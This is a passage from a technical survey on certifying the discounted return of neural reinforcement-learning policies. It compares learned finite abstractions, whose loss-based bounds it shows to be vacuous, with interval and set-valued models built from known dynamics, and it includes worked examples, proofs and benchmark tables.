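| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 3 | 430,000 | 0.0348 | 0.6495 | 2.22 | 0.0022 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 3 | 320,000 | 0.0207 | 0.1314 | 0.037 | 0.0702 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 3 | 370,000 | 0.0267 | 0.5395 | 4.33 | 0.0348 |

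The losses are upper estimates from sampled steps. The measured return gap is the difference between the average discounted return in the simulator and the model's exact value, both at the initial state. The last column is the discounted probability of failing before the episode ends. Failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, not landing safely in LunarLander, and ending outside the safe region in Pendulum.

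These failure values look small partly because discounting gives late failures less weight. A standard Pendulum episode always lasts 200 steps, and a failure at step 200 has weight 0.134. If all the failures happen at step 200, a discounted value of 0.0348 means that about a quarter of the episodes fail.

### What the losses certify

The average value bound turns the two losses into a limit on the average value gap. With the published constant K = 50, CartPole gives

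(0.0050 + 0.99 × 50 × 0.3996)/0.01 ≈ 1,980.

For a discounted probability the bound is 0.99 × 0.3996/0.01 = 39.6. The same calculation for all five tasks gives the following (author's arithmetic).

| Task | Bound on average return gap | Measured return gap at the start | Bound on average gap in a discounted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1,980 | 3.71 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,890 | 2.84 | 37.8 |
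| Acrobot | 3,220 | 2.22 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 650 | 0.037 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 2,670 | 4.33 | 53.4 |
| Largest possible gap | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All of these bounds are vacuous. A bound on a discounted probability is informative only if L_P is below about 0.0101, which is a thirteenth of the LunarLander loss and a fortieth of the CartPole loss. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, L_P would have to be ten times smaller still, about 0.001.

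Correcting the published constant from 50 to 100 would roughly double the return bounds. Replacing K with the computed span of the model's values, which is the difference between its best and worst cells, could reduce the bounds a great deal, perhaps to less than 100 in LunarLander, but the paper doesn't report the spans. The transition part of the bound would still be 99 · L_P times the span, and 99 · L_P is between 13 and 64 for these models. The bounds would therefore still be too large to establish that any cell is better than any other.

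In CartPole, the model's value was within 3.71 of the simulator's on a scale of 100, so the bound overstates the measured gap at the starting state by a factor of more than 500. This is evidence that the model predicts this return reasonably well, but the measured gap is a sample average for one starting state and one selected model, and the table gives no confidence interval.

LunarLander has the smallest gap, 0.037, but that figure is for rescaled rewards. The game gives 100 points for a landing and deducts 100 for a crash, so fitting its rewards between −1/2 and 1/2 means dividing them by at least 200. In the game's own units, the gap is at least 7 points.

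#### The bias as a defence

Delgrange and colleagues noted in 2021 that, because the estimator is biased, the true transition losses will often be lower than the estimates. But bias would have to account for 97 per cent of the CartPole estimate and 92 per cent of the LunarLander estimate to bring the reachability bound just below 1.

That is implausible for CartPole and MountainCar, whose dynamics are deterministic apart from restarts. Their loss comes from merging states. Suppose a car moves a quarter of a cell to the right at every step. It stays in its cell from three quarters of the positions and enters the next cell from the rest. A model that predicts these shares, 0.75 and 0.25, is off by 0.25 where the car stays and by 0.75 where it enters the next cell. Its average loss is 0.375, close to the MountainCar figure, and none of it is bias. No model with these cells can have an average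 loss below 0.25. Smaller cells do not necessarily help. If they are ten times narrower, the car moves two and a half cells per step, and the loss rises to 0.5.

More training may therefore not reduce such losses to 0.01. A Wasserstein distance that treats landing in a neighbouring cell as a small error could give much better certificates from the same models.

Restarts add some bias to the estimated L_P. To keep the long-run distribution well behaved, the 2023 implementation adds a reset state between episodes and stays there with probability 3/4 at each step, so each visit lasts four steps on average. Even an exact model has an estimated loss of at least 0.375 in that state. If the evaluation runs include these steps and episodes last 100 steps, the reset steps alone add 0.014 to the estimated L_P. The reachability bound becomes vacuous at 0.0101, so an exact model would fail the test (author's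 derivation).

### Training on the cells from the start

In work first posted in 2024, Delgrange and colleagues drop the original policy. Their algorithm, WAE-DQN, alternates between updating the encoder and the finite model with the objective of the 2023 method and updating the policy with DQN. The network that estimates the value of each action receives the code instead of the state. Because the cells keep changing during training, the algorithm computes its learning targets with slowly updated copies of both the encoder and the value network.

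The certificate then covers the policy that training produces, so the user does not have to choose between a certified policy and the one originally trained. This does not reduce the losses. For the four policies that leave a room to the right, left, top and bottom, the estimated transition losses are 0.504, 0.778, 0.496 and 0.481. At γ = 0.99, the bounds on the average gap in discounted success lie between 48 and 77.

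A planner combines these room policies to cross a building, a task too long for ordinary training. Each room is a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent has to avoid moving adversaries. In a nine-room building, plain DQN learned to avoid many of the adversaries but not to reach the goal, even with extra rewards for getting closer, three life points and a time limit five times as long. A planner that chose among the four room policies did reach the goal. The table compares the composed finite model's predictions with averages over 30 runs.

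| Rooms | Life points | Adversaries | Success rate | Discounted value in the model | Discounted value in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |

The success rates are impressive for policies trained in single rooms, at least up to 25 rooms. But the model overestimates the discounted values, and in one case it predicts a change in the wrong direction. Raising the life points from one to three in the small building triples the predicted value, while the measured value falls by a factor of seven. More runs succeed with three life points, but the successful runs take much longer. A success rate of 0.70 and a discounted value of 0.010 give an average weight of 0.014 per success, which is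 the weight of a success after about 420 steps.

The theorem for the composed system gives no useful guarantee here. With episodes of 200 steps and an average loss of 0.56, it would bound the difference between two probabilities by about 11,000, even without its extra factors for the change in starting states.

### Hidden states and changing policies

All these methods assume the agent observes the full state. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos et al., 2024) extends the approach to partial observation. The agent learns a latent model and a rule for updating a belief, which is a probability distribution over the model's states given the observations so far. The paper bounds the error from using approximate beliefs. But beliefs form a continuous space even if the model has finitely many states, so a policy that acts on them no longer runs on a finite model in the sense used here.

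Another difficulty is that a certificate expires when the policy changes. The losses are averages over the states and actions of one policy, and further training shifts both. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, ask how far a policy may move before losses measured under the old one stop being informative. Let D be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state. Averaging any non-negative error over the new policy's actions instead of the old one's increases it by a factor of at most D. If G is the average value gap of the new policy over the states that the old one visits, the usual recursion becomes

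G ≤ D · (L_R + γ · K · L_P + γG).

Solving for G replaces 1 − γ in the old bound with 1/D − γ. For the start of an episode, where T is the mean episode length under the old policy, this gives their theorem:

gap ≤ T · (L_R/γ + K · L_P)/(1/D − γ).

The bound requires D to be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, no action may become more than about 1 per cent more likely than before, and an increase of half a per cent doubles the bound. For finite models, Delgrange and colleagues use constants that give K = 100 (corrected from an earlier 50) when rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The bound is about 520,000 for episodes of 200 steps, D = 1.005 and a transition loss of 0.13, which is the loss of the best 2023 model.

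A second theorem concerns safe policy improvement, the guarantee that an update does not make the policy much worse. The real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term, which is the sum of the bounds for the old and new policies. With the same episodes and D, no reward loss, and a transition loss of only 0.001, the error term is about 6,000, while the largest possible improvement is 100.

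*Deep SPI* also fixes the representation bound that divides by the probability of single states and so fails on continuous spaces. Under the new bound, two states with nearby codes have similar values, with high probability over the states that the old policy visits. The paper shows why this matters during training with a small maze in which two corridors end in similar cells. Moving right earns the same reward in both cells, but moving up is very good in one and disastrous in the other. As long as the policy always moves right, the two cells have equal values, and PPO, a widely used training method, gave them the same code. It then could not learn to move up in only one of them, and its return stayed near 4.8. The new algorithm, DeepSPI, gave the cells different codes and reached a return of about 8.

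On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and PPO with the DeepMDP losses, and it had lower transition losses than the DeepMDP variant. The paper presents these results as compatible with its guarantees, which is generous because the experiments used a looser limit on policy changes than the theorem permits. DeepSPI limits these changes through PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a probability beyond a set ratio. The experiments use a public code library's default Atari settings, with γ = 0.99 and ratios of up to 1.1, but at that γ the theorem only permits ratios of up to 1.0101.

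The Atari models aren't finite either, because their states are arrays of real numbers from the encoder's image-processing layers. A mixture of five normal distributions predicts the next array. Similar bounds to those for finite models exist for such spaces, but there is no list of cells for value iteration to run over, so V̂ would have to come from simulation or another approximation. When Delgrange and colleagues trained policies only on runs simulated by this model, the agents made progress in several games, but their median score stayed below the baselines.

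## Lower and upper bounds when the dynamics are known

An analyst who has a formula for the dynamics does not need average losses or sampled runs. The formula and the network's weights determine what can happen from every state in a cell, so the analyst can compute limits that hold for the whole cell and write them into the finite model, which becomes an interval model. Solving it once with the worst numbers in its ranges and once with the best gives lower and upper bounds on the true value of every state in each cell. This guarantee has no confidence level, and it applies to the original network.

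The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, a 1997 conference paper that went online later, Dean, Givan and Leach (2013) start with a finite decision process that is far too large to solve. They group its states into blocks, then split the blocks until the states in each one differ by at most a tolerance ε in their rewards and in their probabilities of moving to any other block. The reduced model therefore has a range for each reward and transition probability, where an ordinary model has a single number. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action, and the model becomes what *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, calls an interval Markov chain.

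### Building the ranges

For a neural policy on a continuous space, the construction has four steps.

1. Divide the states that the policy can reach into finitely many cells.
2. Bound the network's output over each cell.
3. Use these bounds and the formula for the dynamics to bound the reward and the probability of moving to each other cell, for every state in the cell.
4. Solve the model for its lower and upper values.

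**Bounding the network.** A network is a long chain of simple operations, and the easiest method passes a range through them one at a time. Take a cell from 0 to 0.125 and a tiny network with two neurons, max(0, 2x) and max(0, 2x − 0.1), whose output is the first minus the second. The first neuron lies between 0 and 0.25 and the second between 0 and 0.15, so the output must lie between −0.15 and 0.25. In fact it lies between 0 and 0.1. The calculation treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. (Worked numbers in this section are the author's arithmetic unless a source is named.)

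Feedback makes this worse. If the policy chooses the action −x, the next position x + (−x) is always 0, but computing the range of the action separately and adding it to the range of x gives a range twice as wide as the cell. It is better to bound the network and the dynamics as a single function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a program that can do this for any function written as a graph of elementary operations. The program encloses the function between linear functions of the input, which preserves much of the dependence on x, and splits the region where the bounds are too loose. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes such linear bounds for many regions at once on a graphics processor.

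Bacci and Parker instead solve an optimisation problem for each output. Their policies assign a score to every action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A mixed-integer linear program, in which a 0-or-1 variable records whether each neuron is switched on, finds the highest and lowest score that an action can get anywhere in the region. With k actions this means 2k such problems per region. Suppose that the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is highest with scores 2 and 0 and lowest with scores 1 and 0.5, so it lies between 0.62 and 0.88. (The formula printed in the paper uses one minus the lowest score for the competing actions. This is presumably a misprint, because with both scores known to be 0 it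 would cap a probability of 0.5 at 0.27.)

**Bounding the transitions.** In Bacci and Parker's setting, only the policy is random, so the bounds on an action's probability also bound the probability of the transition it causes. Random disturbances require another method. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) builds on one that divides the possible disturbances into pieces of known probability and computes, for each piece, a set containing every next state reachable from the cell. The lower bound on the probability of moving to a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable sets lie inside it. The upper bound counts every piece whose set intersects it. If a reachable set extends beyond the partition, adding an absorbing cell with the worst possible reward at every step keeps the lower bound on the return valid.

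### The discounted recursion

Let r_lo(c) and r_up(c) be the ends of the reward range in cell c, and let Γ(c) be the set of all distributions over next cells that respect the probability ranges and sum to 1. The lower and upper values satisfy

V_lo(c) = r_lo(c) + γ · min Σ p(c′) V_lo(c′)

V_up(c) = r_up(c) + γ · max Σ p(c′) V_up(c′),

where the minimum and the maximum run over all p in Γ(c). Repeated substitution solves both equations, and the error still shrinks by a factor of at least γ per pass. If the lower recursion starts with the worst reward divided by 1 − γ in every cell, each pass can only raise the values towards the solution. The analyst can therefore stop at any pass and keep a valid lower bound, apart from rounding (author's derivation).

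The inner minimisation is a linear program, but a greedy rule solves it. Every next cell first gets its lowest permitted probability. The remaining probability then goes to the cells in order of increasing value, filling each to its upper limit until none is left. Suppose three next cells have values −1, 0 and 2 and probability ranges [0.2, 0.5], [0.1, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.6]. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.5. Of the remaining 0.5, the first cell gets 0.3 and the second gets 0.2. The distribution is then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with an expected value of −0.1. Filling the highest-valued cells first gives the maximum instead, with a distribution of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and an expected value of 1.0. The rule is optimal because any departure from it moves probability from lower-valued cells to higher-valued ones when minimising, and from higher-valued cells to lower-valued ones when maximising.

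The proof that V_lo is a lower bound is short. Let m be the smallest difference V(x) − V_lo(φ(x)) over all states x, or its limit if no state attains it. For a state x in cell c, the true reward is at least r_lo(c). The true next-cell distribution from x belongs to Γ(c), so the minimum in the recursion is no larger than the expected value of V_lo under that distribution. Subtracting the recursion from the Bellman equation gives

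V(x) − V_lo(c) ≥ γ E[V(x′) − V_lo(φ(x′))] ≥ γm.

This holds for every x, so m ≥ γm. Since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers V_up.

The proof holds regardless of why the probabilities are uncertain. In *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs* (2026), the uncertain probabilities are those with which a policy picks its actions. The paper uses a minimising and a maximising recursion on a finite decision process to bound the discounted value of a whole family of policies from below and above.

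The distance between the two values has a familiar limit. If ρ is the widest reward range of any cell and e_P the largest total variation distance between two distributions in the same Γ(c), then

V_up(c) − V_lo(c) ≤ (ρ + γ · e_P · span(V_lo))/(1 − γ)

for every cell (author's derivation). This has the same form as the worst-case bound from the simulation lemma, so interval models don't escape the effective horizon. They can still be much tighter, because the recursion uses each cell's own ranges and counts them only as often as the model visits the cell.

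### Eight cells again

The running example's transitions are exact, so only the rewards need ranges. Each of the eight cells has a reward range extending 1/16 to either side of its mean; in the lowest cell, the range is −1/2 to −3/8. Shifting the reward by 1/16 at every step changes the discounted return by 0.0625/0.1 = 0.625. The ordinary model gives the lowest cell the value −0.657, so its interval is [−1.28, −0.03]. This interval contains all the true values in the cell, which range from −0.909 at x = 0 to −0.682.

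The interval is exactly V̂ plus or minus the worst-case bound, because the reward range is equally wide in every cell. Finer cells narrow this interval but do not tighten the certificate from sampled losses. At γ = 0.9, the interval is ten times as wide as a cell, so splitting every cell in half halves the interval's width.

A four-variable version consists of four independent copies of the chain, and its reward is the average of their rewards. The value at the corner where all four variables are 0 is again −0.909, with the same interval as for one variable.

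| Intervals per variable | Interval for the value at 0 | Cells, one variable | Cells, four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−2.750, 2.250] | 2 | 16 |
| 8 | [−1.282, −0.031] | 8 | 4,096 |
| 32 | [−0.985, −0.672] | 32 | about 1 million |
| 128 | [−0.925, −0.846] | 128 | about 268 million |

An interval of width 0.1 requires 100 cells with one variable and 100 million with four. At γ = 0.99, the same width requires 1,000 cells with one variable and a trillion with four.

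Uniform splitting wastes cells. If the analyst splits only the lowest of the eight cells, the transitions stay exact and the interval at x = 0 narrows from 1.25 to 1.09, a reduction of 0.16 for one added cell. Splitting all eight adds eight cells and reduces the width by 0.625, or about 0.08 per added cell. Splitting the lowest cell helps more per added cell because a run from 0 starts there and often returns soon. In general, the cells to split first are those where the range is wide and the model spends much of its discounted time.

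### Bacci and Parker's experiments

Bacci and Parker developed such abstractions for trained networks in two papers. The first (2020) covers deterministic policies whose chosen action may fail to execute, and its finite model is an ordinary Markov decision process over rectangular regions. The second (2022) covers stochastic policies, which many training methods produce. Its finite model needs intervals because the action probabilities of a stochastic policy can differ greatly between states in the same region.

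The method starts from the region of possible initial states and splits it until, in each piece, the upper and lower bounds on each action's probability differ by less than a threshold. To choose a split, it samples 1,000 states in the piece, computes the policy's action probabilities at those states, and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The samples only guide the splitting, while the bounds come from the optimisation problems and hold for every state. The method then computes the region to which each action leads and continues from there for a fixed number of steps.

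The three benchmarks are a ball that the agent has to keep bouncing, a car that must not hit the car ahead, and an inverted pendulum. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows selected results.

| Benchmark | Steps | Shape of regions | Model states | Bound on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting states | 20 | rectangles | 411 | 0 | 1 |
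| Ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | octagons | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, coarse | 7 | rectangles | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control, fine | 7 | octagons | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The same policy for the ball gets either a bound of 0.63 or a proof of perfect safety, depending on the shape of the regions, so a high bound here is weak evidence of danger. The horizons are short, and Bacci and Parker report that they are typically the longest that fit into three hours on a four-core computer, with most of the time spent building the model rather than solving it. Computing bounds in batches on graphics processors speeds up the model building.

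They target the probability of failure within those few steps. Adding rewards to the tree of regions would not give a useful bound on discounted return, because at γ = 0.99 the first seven steps carry only 6.8 per cent of the total weight. With rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, the correction for the later steps is 46.6, while the largest possible return is 50.

A certificate for return therefore needs a closed model, in which every region the policy can reach lies inside cells the model already contains. It also needs a reward range for each cell and a discounted recursion in place of the step count. Where a cell consists of several pieces with different behaviour, the lower value has to take the worst piece. One of Bacci and Parker's options partly closes the model by merging a new region into an earlier one that contains it. In cruise control with rectangles and the finer threshold, merging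 cuts the time from 176 to 85 minutes but raises the failure bound from 0.040 to 0.084.

### When refinement fails to narrow the range

In the running example, finer cells always narrow the interval, but only because of where the cell boundaries lie. Suppose the boundaries shift slightly, so that from some cell the lower next state, x/2, can fall in either of two neighbouring cells A and B, and the upper one, x/2 + 1/2, in either of C and D. Depending on x, the true probability of each of these four cells is 0 or 1/2, so each gets the range [0, 1/2]. The worst admissible distribution then puts 1/2 on A and 1/2 on B, so the chain in the model always moves to the lower next state, while the real chain does so half the time. Measured with the true values, this lowers the expected next value by 0.45, however small the cells are.

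Gracia and Lahijanian's 2025 paper has a similar example, with a disturbance divided into five equally likely pieces. One of the pieces always carries the system into one of two regions, so their combined probability is at least 1/5. The interval model still allows a distribution that gives both regions zero probability, because it bounds each region's probability separately but not their combined probability.

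Their remedy is a set-valued model, which stores groups of cells instead of separate ranges. In the shifted example, it would assign probability 1/2 to the pair A and B and probability 1/2 to the pair C and D, and the worst case could choose only within each pair. For discounted return the recursion becomes

V_lo(c) = r_lo(c) + γ · Σ P(w) · min V_lo(c′),

where the sum runs over the pieces w of the disturbance and each minimum over the cells that w can reach from c. The proof above carries over, and the greedy rule is no longer necessary (author's derivation). Gracia and Lahijanian prove for reach-avoid problems, in which a system has to reach a target while avoiding unsafe regions, that set-valued models give tighter guarantees than interval models built from the same cells and disturbance pieces.

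In a later paper, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) look for the controller with the highest probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification within a fixed number of steps. They prove that the lower and upper bounds on this probability, and the computed controller's true probability, all converge to the optimum if the abstraction has vanishing ambiguity. This means that the largest Wasserstein distance between two distributions that the model admits for the same state and action shrinks as the cells shrink. The theorem also requires a bounded safe region, a bounded probability density for the next state, and dynamics that are Lipschitz continuous in the state and the disturbance.

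Set-valued models built from reachable sets satisfy the condition. Interval models built from the same sets can fail to satisfy it if the dynamics stretch some set of states in a single step. In the counterexample, the interval for the probability of success at some state remains [0, 1] however finely the uniform grid is refined. In a test on room temperature over 20 steps, the gap between the set-valued bounds fell to within 2 per cent after eight refinements, while the interval model's gap did not shrink. The negative result applies to one way of computing the intervals. Gracia and Lahijanian note that for simple systems, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise, analysts can compute the tightest possible intervals, and models that use them converge.

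None of this is about return, but a similar result holds for it under a smoothness condition (author's derivation). Let h be the largest cell diameter, a the largest Wasserstein distance between two admitted distributions, K_R the steepest slope of the reward and L_V the steepest slope of the true value. Then

V(x) − V_lo(φ(x)) ≤ (K_R · h + γ · L_V · (h + a))/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side goes to zero as h and a do. The difficult requirement is that L_V be finite, because it can be infinite for a policy that switches abruptly between actions.

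### The cost of assuming the worst

A lower value assumes that the worst admissible distribution occurs at every step. Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, put a limit on what this pessimism costs. In their robust problem, the next-state distribution may be any within Wasserstein distance ε of a reference, and the agent maximises its discounted return under the worst choice. The ordinary problem uses the true distribution, which must lie within the same distance of the reference. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward and L_P that of the true transitions, which has to be below 1/γ. After summing their series, the ordinary value exceeds the robust one by at most

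2 · L_r · ε · (1 + γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)).

The factor 2 disappears if the reference is the true chain. The bound is proportional to ε and doesn't depend on the number of state variables. In the running example, L_r = 1 and L_P = 1/2, so the bound with the true chain as the reference is 34.5ε. The actual loss for small ε is 16.4ε, about half as much, because the example's reward depends only on the present state, while the theorem allows it to depend on the next state too. If the dynamics neither shrink nor stretch distances, so that L_P = 1, the bound again grows with the square of the effective horizon, and at γ = 0.99 it is 19,900ε.

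The theorem compares two problems on the continuous space, so it covers the ambiguity in the transitions but not the merging of states into cells. It is also stated for optimal control, whereas for a fixed policy the network must satisfy the smoothness condition too.

### Certificates without cells

The proof for V_lo uses only one of its properties. Any bounded function h that satisfies

h(x) ≤ r(x) + γ E[h(x′)]

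at every state x is a lower bound on V. An interval model produces such a function that is constant on each cell, but other shapes are possible.

*Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) certifies the expected total reward, without discounting, of a trained policy that observes the state with random noise. The method trains a second neural network, h, to satisfy the inequality with γ = 1. A checker then tests the inequality at the points of a grid, with a safety margin that covers the states in between, and any point that fails goes back into the training data. Without discounting, the proof also requires that runs end after a finite number of steps on average. Zhi and colleagues certify policies for CartPole and three tasks with two state variables, and their bounds enclose the averages of 200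 simulated episodes per starting state. The margin replaces the reward at each step with the smallest possible one, which does not loosen the bounds if the reward is the same at every step but can loosen them a great deal if rewards vary. The grid also effectively partitions the state space, and CartPole, with four variables, took up to 3.3 times as long as a two-variable task.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) also avoids the grid. It certifies the discounted cost of networks whose output is the solution of an equation, where the cost per step is a quadratic function of the state and the action. If a certain matrix inequality has a solution P, the total discounted cost from a start x₀ is at most x₀ᵀPx₀, by the same one-step argument with costs in place of rewards. However, the next state has to be a linear function of the current state and the network's internal activations,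 which excludes most of the benchmarks in this field.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies cumulative reward when an attacker can alter what the agent observes. It estimates the policy's performance from sampled runs, so the bound holds only with high probability. The bound also applies to a smoothed version of the policy, so the user again has to deploy something other than the original network.

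### Tool support

Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) present *IntervalMDP.jl*, a Julia package that solves interval models for both discounted rewards and reachability, so this no longer requires special code. It sorts the next cells and assigns the probabilities in parallel, on a CPU or GPU. It accepts one reward per state rather than a range, so computing both bounds takes two runs, one with the lower rewards and the worst probabilities and one with the upper rewards and the best probabilities.

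Mathiesen and colleagues compared the new package with PRISM and bmdp-tool, the only other tools they knew of for such models, on 35 models with up to tens of millions of transitions. Computing the probability of reaching a target within 200 steps in the largest model took bmdp-tool 6,865 seconds, PRISM 1,235 seconds, and the new package 372 seconds on a CPU and 30 seconds on a GPU. The package can also calculate with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the certificate.

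The components of an interval certificate for discounted return thus exist, but in separate programs. Bacci and Parker's code bounds networks but does not handle rewards, while IntervalMDP.jl handles discounted rewards but needs the ranges as input. One reason the field has neglected return appears in the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, which considers reward functions too imprecise to specify what a robot should do and recommends temporal logic.

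### Unknown dynamics and many variables

Interval models require known dynamics, which is the most obvious objection to them. A simulator's source code specifies its dynamics, so the certificate is provably valid for the simulator. For a physical robot, the formula for the dynamics is an approximation. An analyst who can prove a bound on its error can widen all the ranges accordingly, with a penalty of the kind that Neufeld and Sester describe.

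When the dynamics are unknown, the ranges have to come from data. An interval model needs limits that hold for every state in a cell, but recorded steps give only an average over the states that happened to occur, so some assumption about smoothness is also needed. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes one procedure based on sampled data and another based on Lipschitz constants. In the second, many ranges start at zero because the enlarged reachable sets include transitions that never occur in the data.

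*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) also estimates the smoothness from the data. With n samples and d state variables, its errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(3 + d)). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data with one variable and 128 times as much with four. The convergence guarantee is asymptotic, so an analyst cannot use it alone to determine how wide the ranges must be for a given data set. A data-driven interval model also lacks the certainty that distinguishes this approach from the sampled losses, although it can still keep the original network.

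The other objection is the number of cells, which is usually limited by splitting only where necessary. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) checks whether neighbouring trajectories of a controlled system converge. Wherever the check fails, it halves the cell along all n variables, which produces 2ⁿ smaller cells, or 16 with four variables. Bacci and Parker split along one direction at a time, so each split adds only one region.

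Adaptive splitting works better for such yes-or-no conditions than for return. A cell that passes the check needs no further splitting, so cells can stay large where the condition holds by a wide margin. With return, every cell the policy visits adds its reward range to the final interval, so no visited cell is ever exempt from further splitting, and the number of cells saved depends on how much of the space the policy avoids. Dividing each of LunarLander's eight state variables into 100 intervals would make 10¹⁶ cells. An interval certificate is therefore realistic only if the policy keeps the spacecraft in a very small part of the state space, or if the user accepts a much wider interval.
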